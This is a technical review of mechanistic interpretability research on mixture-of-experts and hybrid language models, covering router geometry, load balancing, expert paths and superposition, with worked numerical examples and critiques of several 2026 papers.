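# Mechanistic interpretability of mixture-of-experts and hybrid models, and the comparison with modules in the brain

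## The models, their parts and the tools for studying them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Training sets its billions of parameters automatically, so nobody can look up what a given parameter is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which internal parts of a trained network compute what, and how those parts combine to produce the output.

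Two widespread designs seem to give researchers a head start in interpreting models, because they already divide the network into parts. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A hybrid model uses two different kinds of layer to carry information along the text. Engineers made these divisions mostly to reduce computation, and researchers can ask whether the parts also do different jobs. They often compare such parts with regions of the brain, some of which respond far more to one kind of input, such as faces or language, than to anything else.

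### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

Most current language models are transformers or close relatives of the transformer, which is a stack of layers. For each token the model holds a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the update that one layer makes as

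$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

Here $r^{(l)}$ is the vector on entry to layer $l$. The attention part of the layer compares the current token with earlier ones and adds $\Delta r_{\text{attn}}$, a weighted mix of information from those tokens. The feed-forward part processes each token separately and adds $\Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$. After the last layer, a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ convert the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is the sum of every part's contribution, and several of the tools below depend on this.

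Inside the feed-forward layer, an input $x$ first becomes a list of intermediate numbers, the neurons, and then a vector of the original size again. In the version that most MoE models use, the two steps are

$$h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth function that squashes strongly negative numbers to almost zero and leaves large positive ones almost alone. Each neuron $h_j$ has its own column in $W_{\text{down}}$, and that column is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. In a dense model, every token passes through all of these neurons in every layer.

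### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer replaces the one feed-forward network with $N$ of them, plus a router. "Expert" is an engineer's name for one of these networks and does not imply a subject that it knows. The router is a small learned matrix $R$ with one row per expert, and the layer uses it to compute a score for each expert:

$$s = Rx$$

A softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, then gives each expert a probability. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and does not run the others at all for this token, which is where the saving comes from. The output is a weighted sum over the chosen set $T$:

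$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

with $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ its routing weight. All this happens afresh for each token in each MoE layer. Which properties of the text the rows of $R$ come to match is an empirical matter, which the next section takes up. The ratio $k/N$ is the routing sparsity, and a smaller ratio means a sparser model: Herbst and colleagues put it at 0.25 for Mixtral-8x7B, an early open MoE model, and at about 0.06 for the later Qwen3-30B-A3B.

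Take a layer with four experts and a token for which the router probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With $k = 2$ the layer runs experts 1 and 2. Their probabilities add up to 0.80, and many models divide by that sum so that the weights total one again. Expert 1 then has weight 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and expert 2 has 0.30/0.80 = 0.375:

$$y = 0.625\,E_1(x) + 0.375\,E_2(x)$$

Other models skip this renormalisation and use 0.50 and 0.30 unchanged. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) writes the layer this way. The two experts are mixed in a ratio of five to three either way, but renormalising makes the whole output 1.25 times as large relative to the residual stream it is added to.

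The factor can be much larger than 1.25 in real models, which have many more experts and flatter probabilities. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the top 8 of 256 experts hold on average only 0.182 of the probability, according to *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), so renormalising multiplies the weights by about 5.5. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) lists OLMoE (a small open model that recurs throughout this literature) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite as trained without renormalisation, and Granite-3.0-3B-A800M and Moonlight as trained with it. In *Reason for norm_topk_prob=false?*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, sohampnow asked why OLMoE does not renormalise, and the developers answered that they had not tested the alternative and had kept a software library's default.

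Once trained, though, a model depends on the rule it was trained with. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) reports the effect of switching renormalisation on in OLMoE while also changing the number of active experts. With four active experts, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 1,823 times higher than under the original rule. With sixteen, it was 8.26 times higher. The arithmetic predicts this pattern, because when the layer keeps fewer experts, their summed probability is smaller and the unwanted amplification is larger.

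Some MoE layers also have a shared expert, a feed-forward network that processes every token without being selected by the router. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) compares public implementations and finds that some add the shared expert's output at full weight, some scale it with a learned gate, and some have no shared expert. Some models also multiply the routed experts' combined output by a constant, which is 2.5 in DeepSeek-V3 and 2.827 in Kimi K2. The shared expert complicates interpretability because the routed experts need not do whatever it already does for every token.

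Training an MoE model also requires load balancing, which pushes the model to spread tokens evenly across the experts. Lasy and colleagues explain that without it, models tend to use only a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on improves faster, so it becomes even more likely to be selected. The usual remedy is to add a term to the training objective that penalises uneven use. In the four-expert layer with $k = 2$, perfect balance would mean that each expert processes half of all tokens. The penalty does not depend on subject matter, and Lasy and colleagues argue that it can work against clear specialisation. If a small training batch consists mostly of legal text, balancing that batch forces legal tokens onto many different experts.

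### State-space layers and hybrid models

Attention keeps a separate record of each earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text and its computation grows with the square of that length. State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state and update it with each token, so their computation grows only in proportion to length. However, they cannot go back to an individual earlier token. In their review *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) conclude that attention keeps an advantage on tasks that require exact retrieval.

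A hybrid model combines attention layers with state-space or other recurrent layers, usually interleaved in a fixed ratio. Jamba, for example, has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. A hybrid can also include MoE layers, as Jamba does.

Both designs are now common among the best models with disclosed architectures. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, tabulate eleven high-performing open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) as of 22 September 2026. Ten of the eleven have far fewer active parameters than total parameters. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for a given token. The table doesn't label any model an MoE, but it is safe to infer from the parameter counts that these ten are. Earlier in the year, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic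 Paths*, noted that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models, were all MoEs.

Five of the eleven models are hybrids that mix attention with recurrent layers, including Kimi K3 and three from the Qwen family. In *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) call hybridisation the leading paradigm among state-of-the-art open-weight models, which somewhat overstates a share of five in eleven. They count the MiniMax family among their examples, but according to Tan and colleagues, MiniMax has gone back to attention alone. The trend towards hybrids is clearer than their current share. In a wider inventory of releases, Tan and colleagues classify none of 6 as hybrid in 2022–2023, 9 of 25 in 2024–2025 and 17 of 27 in 2026, although their category also includes models that mix two kinds of attention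 and have no recurrent layer.

### Features, superposition and polysemanticity

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. Researchers usually assume that the model represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. The feature is active to the extent that the activation vector points in that direction.

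Superposition is the main reason that interpreting a network takes more than listing the feature each neuron represents. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in the plane whose axes are the neurons. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring along either of the other directions gives −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes that interference. When the first two are active together, both with strength 1, measuring along each gives 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well for features that seldom occur together, and text has many such features.

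In the same picture, the first neuron takes a value of 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. It is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. A monosemantic neuron would respond to only one concept. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features at right angles in the plane, turned 45 degrees from the axes, do not overlap, yet both neurons respond to both features. Polysemantic neurons are therefore evidence for superposition, but not proof of it. The term "polysemantic" can also describe a whole expert or an expert path, which is the sequence of experts that a token visits across layers. A polysemantic expert may well contain monosemantic neurons, so it is necessary to specify whether the term refers to a neuron, an expert or a path.

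### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. If it succeeds on held-out examples, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Herbst and colleagues use a variant called k-sparse probing, in which the classifier may use only a handful of neurons (k here is the number of neurons, not experts). They choose the neurons whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the property. A concept is stored compactly if one neuron can predict it, and spread out if the prediction takes 64.

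The logit lens takes a vector $v$ from the middle of the network, such as an expert's output, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if $v$ were the network's final vector. The result, $vW_U$, ranks the words in the vocabulary by how strongly the vector pushes them up. The method is unreliable in early layers, where the vectors are still far from the form that the unembedding matrix was trained on.

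Direct logit attribution uses the same idea to estimate how much one part's output raised or lowered the logit of a chosen word $t$. It uses a linear approximation of the final normalisation so that the contributions of all parts add up. Suppose that in the four-expert layer, before weighting, expert 1's output would raise the logit of $t$ by 2 and expert 2's would lower it by 1. With the weights 0.625 and 0.375, their contributions are 1.25 and −0.375, and the layer's net effect is 0.875. The method counts only direct effects on the logit, so an expert whose output matters because a later layer transforms it gets little or no credit.

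A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second, small network that researchers train on a model's activations. An encoder converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ in which only a few entries are non-zero, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from those entries:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

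In the version that Lasy and colleagues use, $\sigma$ keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Researchers hope that each entry of $z$ will represent one feature. Herbst and colleagues object that every layer needs its own autoencoder and a great deal of data. Experts are appealing partly because they are already part of the model.

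The methods described so far only observe the model, whereas ablation changes it. A researcher removes a part, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures what gets worse. In an MoE layer, "removing an expert" can mean two things. If expert 1 is removed in the example, one can leave its place empty and keep $0.375\,E_2(x)$, or let expert 3 take its place, in which case experts 2 and 3 have renormalised weights of 0.667 and 0.333. These are different experiments, and the rule for weighting the remaining experts can distort the results of either. *What We Keep of What We Forget* found that when half of the experts were removed and others took their place, renormalising the remaining weights raised Granite's score on a set of benchmarks by 2.08 points but lowered OLMoE's by 3.39 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's by 4.67. If one rule had been applied to all three models,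 part of the apparent effect of losing experts would have come from wrong scaling.

Activation patching is a more delicate intervention. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in and which city the Colosseum is in. They then copy the activations of one part of the model from the first run into the second. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that part carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. In MoE models, however, a patch to the residual stream also changes the scores in later routers, so the answer may move because different experts ran.

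### Active, describable, modular

Studies of experts make three claims that need different evidence: that a part is active on certain inputs, that a person can describe it in words, and that it is a module.

The simplest measure of an expert's activity is the number of tokens routed to it, but Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert's output may be close to zero. They therefore measure the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, though this is still only a proxy for the expert's influence on the answer. If expert 1 in the example has an output of length 0.2 and expert 2 one of length 4, the vectors they add have lengths 0.125 and 1.5. Expert 2's vector is twelve times as long, although the router ranked expert 1 first.

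Researchers usually automate the descriptions of experts. One language model reads the texts on which an expert was most active and writes a one-sentence label, and another is scored on how well it can use the label to tell texts that activate the expert from texts that do not. A high score means the label predicts when the expert is active, but as Herbst and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that the expert has any causal effect on the output. A label written from the twenty strongest examples may also miss whatever the expert does the rest of the time.

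From here on, a module means a part that does a distinct job and can be changed with little effect on other jobs. To show that a part is a module, a researcher has to intervene on it and measure the effect on both its own job and at least one other. Suppose that expert 1 is highly active on computer code, that the label "closes brackets" fits it well, and that a researcher removes it. If the model still closes brackets, perhaps because expert 3 now runs in its place, the label was accurate but the model didn't need the expert. If the model stops closing brackets and its French grammar also gets much worse, the expert mattered for brackets but isn't a bracket module. If the model stops closing brackets and its French grammar is largely unaffected, there is some evidence that the expert is a module, but only with respect to the other abilities the researcher tested.

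## What the router reads and how its choices combine across layers

A router multiplies a token's vector, called the hidden state, $h$, by a matrix with one row per expert, so an expert's score is high when $h$ points in roughly the same direction as that expert's row. Each score is only a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, so earlier layers must already have computed any more complicated property of the text that the router uses.

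Two groups started from this linearity and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) concludes that expert choice is at least as hard to interpret as the hidden states, which researchers don't fully understand even in dense models. Ye and colleagues conclude that linearity lets them exactly separate what drives routing from what doesn't, and that a token's sequence of experts has a readable meaning.

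### Similar states get similar scores

The scores of two tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ differ by $R(h_i - h_j)$, so if the states are close, the scores must be close too. Wang and colleagues turn this into a bound:

$$\lVert Rh_i - Rh_j\rVert \;\le\; \lVert R\,\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert \;+\; \lVert R(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\rVert$$

Here $\Pi$ projects onto the directions that account for most of the hidden states' size in a sample of text. The norm $\lVert R\,\Pi\rVert$ is the most the router can stretch a vector lying in those directions, and the last term covers what the projection leaves out. The bound is only an upper limit on the difference in scores, so two very different states can still get the same scores if their difference is perpendicular to every row of the router.

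In DeepSeek-V2-Lite the actual differences between scores were far below the bound, so the bound is a weak guarantee and the plots are better evidence. Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of tokens in 16 sequences of web text, at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with close hidden states had close scores, while pairs with distant states had scores anywhere from close to distant, so the plotted points form a triangle. They also compared whole sequences, 100 of web text and 100 of mathematics, and found that sequences with more similar average states used the experts more similarly. A web sequence and a mathematics sequence usually had less similar states than two sequences from the same source, which would explain why earlier researchers saw different experts used for different subjects. The abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar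 expert use, but it isn't necessary, because some pairs of tokens with distant states also had close scores.

Two hidden states with similar router scores can still go to different experts, because the layer keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring experts. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the selection stays the same if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest-scoring expert selected and the highest-scoring expert left out. If that gap is 0.02, moving each of the two scores slightly more than 0.01 toward the other swaps them. An appendix test by Wang and colleagues suggests that swaps are common. They removed the weaker directions from the hidden states, keeping 1,200 of 2,048. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but at lower ranks, such as sixth place, more than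 40% of tokens got a different expert. So directions that hardly affect the distance between two states can still change which experts run.

The hidden state also depends on context, and more so in deeper layers. When Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into computer code, gpt-oss-20b used mostly the same experts for it in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

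### What load balancing does to the router

Tokens in the same text tend to have a good deal in common, and in many models their hidden states grow more alike with depth. If the router responded to what they share, it would send them all to the same few experts, which is what load balancing penalises. Wang and colleagues work this out in a simplified model, where each state is a shared vector plus an individual part that averages to zero: $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$. When the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and the average probabilities over $n$ tokens and $N$ experts are

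$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{softmax}(Rh_i) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} + \frac{1}{N}\left(R\mu - \overline{R\mu}\,\mathbf{1}\right)$$

where $\overline{R\mu}$ is the mean of the entries of $R\mu$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The individual parts have cancelled. Perfect balance requires the bracket to be zero, so the shared vector must add the same amount to every expert's score. Suppose that there are two experts and that $\mu$ adds 0.2 to the score of one and subtracts 0.2 from the other's. Their average probabilities are then about 0.6 and 0.4. If $\mu$ adds 0.2 to both, or nothing to either, the averages are 0.5 each.

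This derivation applies to small scores and a router trained only to balance, and Wang and colleagues expect only a partial effect in real models. They see something like it in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty. Its hidden states keep growing more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs don't, and the router puts little weight on the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, which was trained without such a penalty, shows no sign of this. The comparison is weak because Trinity-Mini was also trained with a different optimiser, and because its hidden states don't grow more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

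Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, ran a much better controlled comparison. They trained two models with a billion parameters from the same starting point, one with the usual penalty and one with a rule that adjusts a bias for each expert. Under the bias rule, the layer selects experts by $s_i + b_i$ and raises $b_i$ slightly whenever expert $i$ has received too few tokens, so balancing never changes the router's rows directly. With the penalty, the average cosine similarity between rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 in the three layers they examined. With the biases it was 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13. (The run with the penalty also included a second, smaller penalty on the size of the scores, so the two runs differed in slightly more than the balancing rule.)

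When the model learns from a token, the gradient updates to the selected expert's router row and to each row of the expert's input matrices are multiples of that token's hidden state. Each router row therefore becomes a weighted sum of the hidden states of the tokens its expert has processed. The balancing penalty adds a multiple of every token's hidden state to every router row, whichever experts processed the token, so the rows move towards a common average.

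Cosine similarity alone doesn't show that the router has less information to tell experts apart, although Ahrac and colleagues interpret the similar rows that way. The rows (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet a softmax gives the same probabilities for them as for (0, 1) and (0, −1), because the common part cancels. This cancellation also makes their finding compatible with the derivation above, which requires only that the shared direction affects all experts equally. That is true if the rows all contain none of that direction, as seems to be the case in gpt-oss-20b, or if they all contain the same amount of it.

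If a router row is mostly a summary of past tokens, an explicit summary should work nearly as well. Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with one that keeps a running average of the hidden states sent to each expert and matches new tokens to the nearest average. It balanced the load better than any of their other variants, but perplexity rose modestly. A router that never learns does clearly worse. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) froze random routers in a 0.9-billion-parameter model and got a perplexity of 16.14, against 12.91 with learned ones. Because the router is linear, even a random matrix sends similar states to similar experts, so some division of labour exists before training, and learning improves it.

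### Three cases where routing is hard to read

Wang and colleagues don't think this account makes experts interpretable, and they offer three cases. One uses 30 competition mathematics questions, each answered by many different reasoning models. They ran these solutions through three MoE models and, for each solution, found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the processing. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. The sets for solutions to the same question written by two different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than the sets for solutions to different questions written by one model. Two equally large sets with a 60% overlap share three quarters of their experts, which is still a lot of agreement. All the texts were competition mathematics, so the comparison can't show how far the overlap would fall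 for another subject. I find the result less mysterious than Wang and colleagues do. The wording habits of the model that wrote a solution apparently affect routing about as much as the choice of question does.

The other two cases concern the difference between a prompt and the answer that follows. The researchers tested Ling-mini on pairs of prompts that were alike in one respect and different in another, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain or in mathematical language. The model routed both prompts in a pair to almost the same experts. Once it began to answer, the routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing on the prompts did not predict which. Any study that records routing only while a model reads a prompt could miss such differences.

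In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an unrelated encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. Expert usage diverged only when the model generated its answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the overlap occurs because the last layers represent the upcoming output, and gpt-oss-20b begins its answers with the same few tokens whatever the prompt. Consistent with this, the overlap was weaker without the chat template (the fixed formatting around a conversation), and ERNIE-4.5, a non-reasoning model, showed no comparable overlap. Routing in late layers may therefore be interpretable in terms of what the model is about to write.

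### The part of the hidden state that the router cannot use

Ye and colleagues ask which part of the hidden state can affect the router at all. With $N$ experts, the rows of $R$ span at most $N$ directions, while the hidden state has thousands. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of $R$, which gives a set of perpendicular unit vectors $V$ that span the same directions as the rows.
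2. Project the hidden state onto those directions, $h^{\text{vis}} = VV^\top h$. This is the visible part, which they call control.
3. Subtract it from the hidden state, $h^{\text{blind}} = h - h^{\text{vis}}$. This is the invisible part, which they call content. It is perpendicular to every row, so $Rh^{\text{blind}} = 0$.

If the hidden state is $h = (2, 1, 3)$ and the router's rows are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$, the scores are 2 and 3, so the router chooses expert 2. The rows span the plane of the first two coordinates, so the part of $h$ visible to the router is $(2, 1, 0)$ and the invisible part is $(0, 0, 3)$. Changing the 3 does not affect either score.

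The split still counts the first coordinate as visible, even though it adds 2 to both scores and so has no effect on which expert wins. Labzin and colleagues remove such shared shifts by subtracting the average row, here $(1, 0.5, 0)$, from each row before the decomposition. That leaves $(0, -0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5, 0)$, so only the second coordinate is visible. In a real model this removes one direction out of 32 or more, but it may be a large one because the rows can have a lot in common.

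Normalisation is a more serious complication. The appendix in which Ye and colleagues derive the split defines $h$ as the residual stream before the feed-forward part of the layer, applies $R$ to it directly and never mentions normalisation. In the usual design, which Wang and colleagues write out, the router receives a normalised vector instead. The common form of normalisation divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

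$$\hat{h} = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)}$$

The size depends on all the coordinates, including those in the invisible part. In the example, with all gains equal to 1, $\text{rms}(h)$ is 2.16 and the scores become 0.93 and 1.39. If the third coordinate rises from 3 to 30, the scores fall to 0.12 and 0.17. Expert 2 still has the higher score, because dividing every score by the same positive number can't change their order, but its softmax probability drops from 0.61 to 0.51. The invisible part therefore affects how strongly the layer weights each expert.

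It can even change the selection in a model that balances its load with biases, because the biases do not shrink along with the scores. Suppose expert 1 has a bias of 0.1 and expert 2 has none. Their totals are 1.03 and 1.39 before the change, and 0.22 and 0.17 after it, so the router now selects expert 1. The gains also affect which vectors change the score. For the row $(1, 0, 1)$, the vector $(1, 0, -1)$ contributes nothing, but if the gain doubles the third coordinate, the vector becomes $(1, 0, -2)$ and contributes −1. Multiplying the gains into $R$ before the decomposition accounts for this effect.

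The claim that the invisible part cannot influence selection is therefore exact for the vector that enters the router. For the residual stream, it holds only if the gains are included and the model has no selection biases. It also applies to only one layer at a time, since the part that does not affect this router may well affect a later one.

### What the two parts contain

Ye and colleagues applied the split to about two million tokens in six models with 32 to 128 experts per layer. They trained probes to predict the top-ranked expert at the current layer and at the next:

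| Input to the probe | Expert at the current layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Invisible part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% figure is a check on the method, and it suggests that normalisation makes little difference in practice. Ye and colleagues propose that the visible part selects an expert and is then little use for routing, while the experts transform the invisible part into the next layer's routing signal. They call this a control signal that "rotates" from layer to layer. They note that the visible parts of adjacent layers point in quite different directions, whereas the cosine similarity between invisible parts settles at 0.75–0.90.

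The invisible part may predict the next router's choice better simply because it is almost the whole vector. OLMoE has 64 experts and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, so the visible part covers at most about 3% of the dimensions. If the next router's rows pointed in random directions, about 97% of what it could use would lie in this layer's invisible part, even before any expert had transformed the hidden state. The 35% accuracy is also well above the less than 1% expected from guessing evenly among 128 experts, so Ye and colleagues understate it by calling it "almost no information".

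Visible parts can also have low similarity when the information stays the same. If one router used coordinates 1 to 64 and the next used 65 to 128, and the model copied the same 64 numbers across, the cosine similarity would be zero. Labzin and colleagues tested for this hidden continuity in four models. They rotated each layer's visible coordinates into the best common alignment and fitted one linear step to predict each layer's state from the one before. That step explained 39–71% of the variance, which was 79–90% as much as steps fitted separately for each layer. The benefit almost disappeared when they shuffled which token was which during the alignment. Much of the apparent rotation is therefore a change of coordinates, and more of the routing signal carries over from layer to layer than the probes indicate.

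They also compared the visible part with an equally small set of the hidden state's strongest directions. Those directions were easier to predict from one layer to the next, with 79–86% of the variance explained, against 37–54% for the visible part. But they recovered only 41–80% of the selected experts, while the visible part recovered about 99% or more. Smooth change across layers is thus a general property of the residual stream, not evidence of a special control signal. The visible part is distinctive in how precisely it determines which experts are selected.

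The same size problem affects another claim by Ye and colleagues, that routing ignores surface features. Their probes found that language, token identity and position were encoded mainly in the invisible part, most clearly in the middle layers. But a random 3% of the dimensions would probably also contain less of this information than the other 97%, and Ye and colleagues report no comparison with a random part of equal size. The claim does agree with a result from Lasy and colleagues, who could predict expert choice in gpt-oss-20b far better from sparse autoencoder features than from statistics about which tokens go to which experts.

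A token's expert selections across all layers together retain much of the information about its identity, whatever a single layer discards. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recorded which four experts gpt-oss-20b selected at each of its 24 layers and trained a small network to predict the token from those selections alone. It was right 63.1% of the time, out of a vocabulary of about 200,000. A larger network that received the records of 32 consecutive tokens, and could therefore also use regularities in language, recovered 91.2% of tokens. This doesn't contradict the probe results, because the record includes the earliest and latest layers, where Ye and colleagues also find surface features in the visible part.

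The names "control" and "content" also suggest a cleaner division than the models make, since the selected expert receives both parts. Ahrac and colleagues kept the experts' selection and weights fixed in OLMoE and removed only the component along the router row from each selected expert's input. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical one of 32 comparison directions, so the experts also compute with the direction that the router used to select them.

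### Do expert paths have a single meaning?

Ye and colleagues claim that single experts are polysemantic while expert paths are monosemantic. They recorded the top-ranked expert at each layer from 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they traced 500 colons and found visibly different paths depending on whether the colon belonged to a Python type annotation, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes.

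With 32 experts at each of nine layers, there are $32^9$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, possible paths. Ten million tokens form about $5 \times 10^{13}$ pairs, so if routing were uniform and independent across layers, only one or two pairs of tokens would be expected to share a path. Ye and colleagues report thousands of coherent groups, so the choices at different layers must depend heavily on each other, fall on relatively few experts, or both.

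The coherence of the groups is less surprising. Two different hidden states can easily share an expert at one layer, as the triangle in Wang and colleagues' plots shows, but they are unlikely to do so at nine layers in a row, so tokens with an identical path will mostly have had similar hidden states throughout. A group of ten such tokens is also only one millionth of the dataset, and ten near neighbours out of ten million would look related under almost any reasonable measure of similarity. A single expert is the top choice for about 300,000 of these tokens on average, and it is very unlikely that those would all be about one thing. Comparing experts with paths therefore largely means comparing big groups with tiny ones.

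A second experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this reading, although they draw a different conclusion from it. Exact paths exist only for the router, so to compare the visible and invisible parts of the hidden state, they sorted the tokens into 32 clusters at each layer, using either part alone or the whole state. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters at all nine layers. In all three cases, at least 95% of the groups passed an automated check for interpretability. Dividing the tokens this finely therefore gives interpretable groups even when the clusters are based only on the part of the hidden state that the router cannot read.

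The groups did differ in vocabulary. A sample of ten tokens from a group contained on average 4.3 distinct tokens when the clusters came from the visible part, 1.4 when they came from the whole state and 1.1 when they came from the invisible part. The invisible part mostly grouped repetitions of the same word, while the visible part grouped different words with a related function. I think this difference, which narrowness doesn't explain, is the paper's best evidence that routing tracks something more abstract than word identity. But variants such as "Exhibition" and "exhibition" can count as distinct tokens. The visible part of gpt-oss-20b also has at most 32 dimensions out of 2,880, so clusters based on it may merge different words because it contains less detail. Clustering on a random set of 32 dimensions would show how much of the 4.3 is due to this lack of detail.

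### What happens when layers share a router

Gu and colleagues counted paths in their own model, which has 24 MoE layers with 16 experts each and so allows about $10^{29}$ paths. In a test set of 7.18 million tokens they found 6.26 million different paths, or about 1.15 tokens per path. They describe tokens as clustering into a small fraction of the possible paths, but any sample this small would do so, since 7.18 million tokens can't occupy more than 7.18 million paths. The entropy of the paths, a measure of how varied they are, was 22.20 bits, close to the maximum of 22.78 for a sample of this size. A list of what each full-length path means would therefore need almost as many entries as the text has tokens.

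They propose making the paths less varied by having each block of four consecutive layers share one router. The hidden state changes only gradually, so a shared router tends to make similar choices throughout the block. To measure this, they paired each expert with a counterpart in the next layer. A token's top-ranked experts in neighbouring layers were counterparts 85.6% of the time with shared routers and 62% of the time with separate ones. Even allowing for the pairing, 62% is far above the one in sixteen expected by chance. It contradicts the approximation in their appendix that separate routers choose almost independently, and it fits the continuity that Labzin and colleagues found.

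The shared routers reduced the number of distinct paths to 5.11 million and the entropy to 21.14 bits. Perplexity fell from 12.91 to 12.29, and average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 47.5% to 49.6%. In a model with 16 billion parameters, sharing routers improved scores on 10 of 12 benchmarks. Consistent routes seem to help these models learn, but better predictions are not evidence that the routes are easier to interpret. With both shared and separate routers, Gu and colleagues found paths dominated by punctuation, personal names or verbs of speech.

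Gu and colleagues also tested more directly how many paths a model needs. After 1.25% of training, they identified the most frequent paths and allowed only those for the rest of training. Average accuracy was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100, and 48.9% with 500, which is about the same as the 48.7% without any restriction. With 500 paths, each would carry about 14,000 tokens of the test set on average. Such broad paths could hardly be as specific as the groups that Ye and colleagues describe, so the few paths that are enough to run a model are unlikely to be the ones with a single meaning.

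## Whether experts store fewer overlapping features than dense layers

Ye and colleagues call a path monosemantic, and Lasy and colleagues ask whether a single concept explains an expert's routing, based on which tokens go where. How an expert stores features once it runs is a separate question. An expert that receives only legal text could still pack hundreds of legal features into overlapping directions, and an expert that receives many kinds of text could give each feature its own direction. Researchers have compared this storage in MoE and dense models using a toy model, probes and a variant of the sparse autoencoder, and "monosemantic" has a different meaning in each comparison.

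### Why routing might reduce superposition

Most features are rare, so if a dense layer reserved a neuron for chess openings, it would compute that neuron on every token even though the neuron would almost always be inactive. The model predicts better if the same neuron also represents other features. In an MoE layer, a neuron requires no computation on tokens that don't use its expert. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, argue that this removes much of the pressure to share neurons.

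Routing also changes how common a feature is among the tokens an expert processes. Suppose a feature occurs in 1% of all tokens, and the router sends all of them to one expert, which handles an eighth of the text. The feature is then active in 8% of that expert's tokens. Overlap causes errors when two features are active together, so overlap between features that an expert handles regularly is likely to do more harm than the same overlap in a dense layer.

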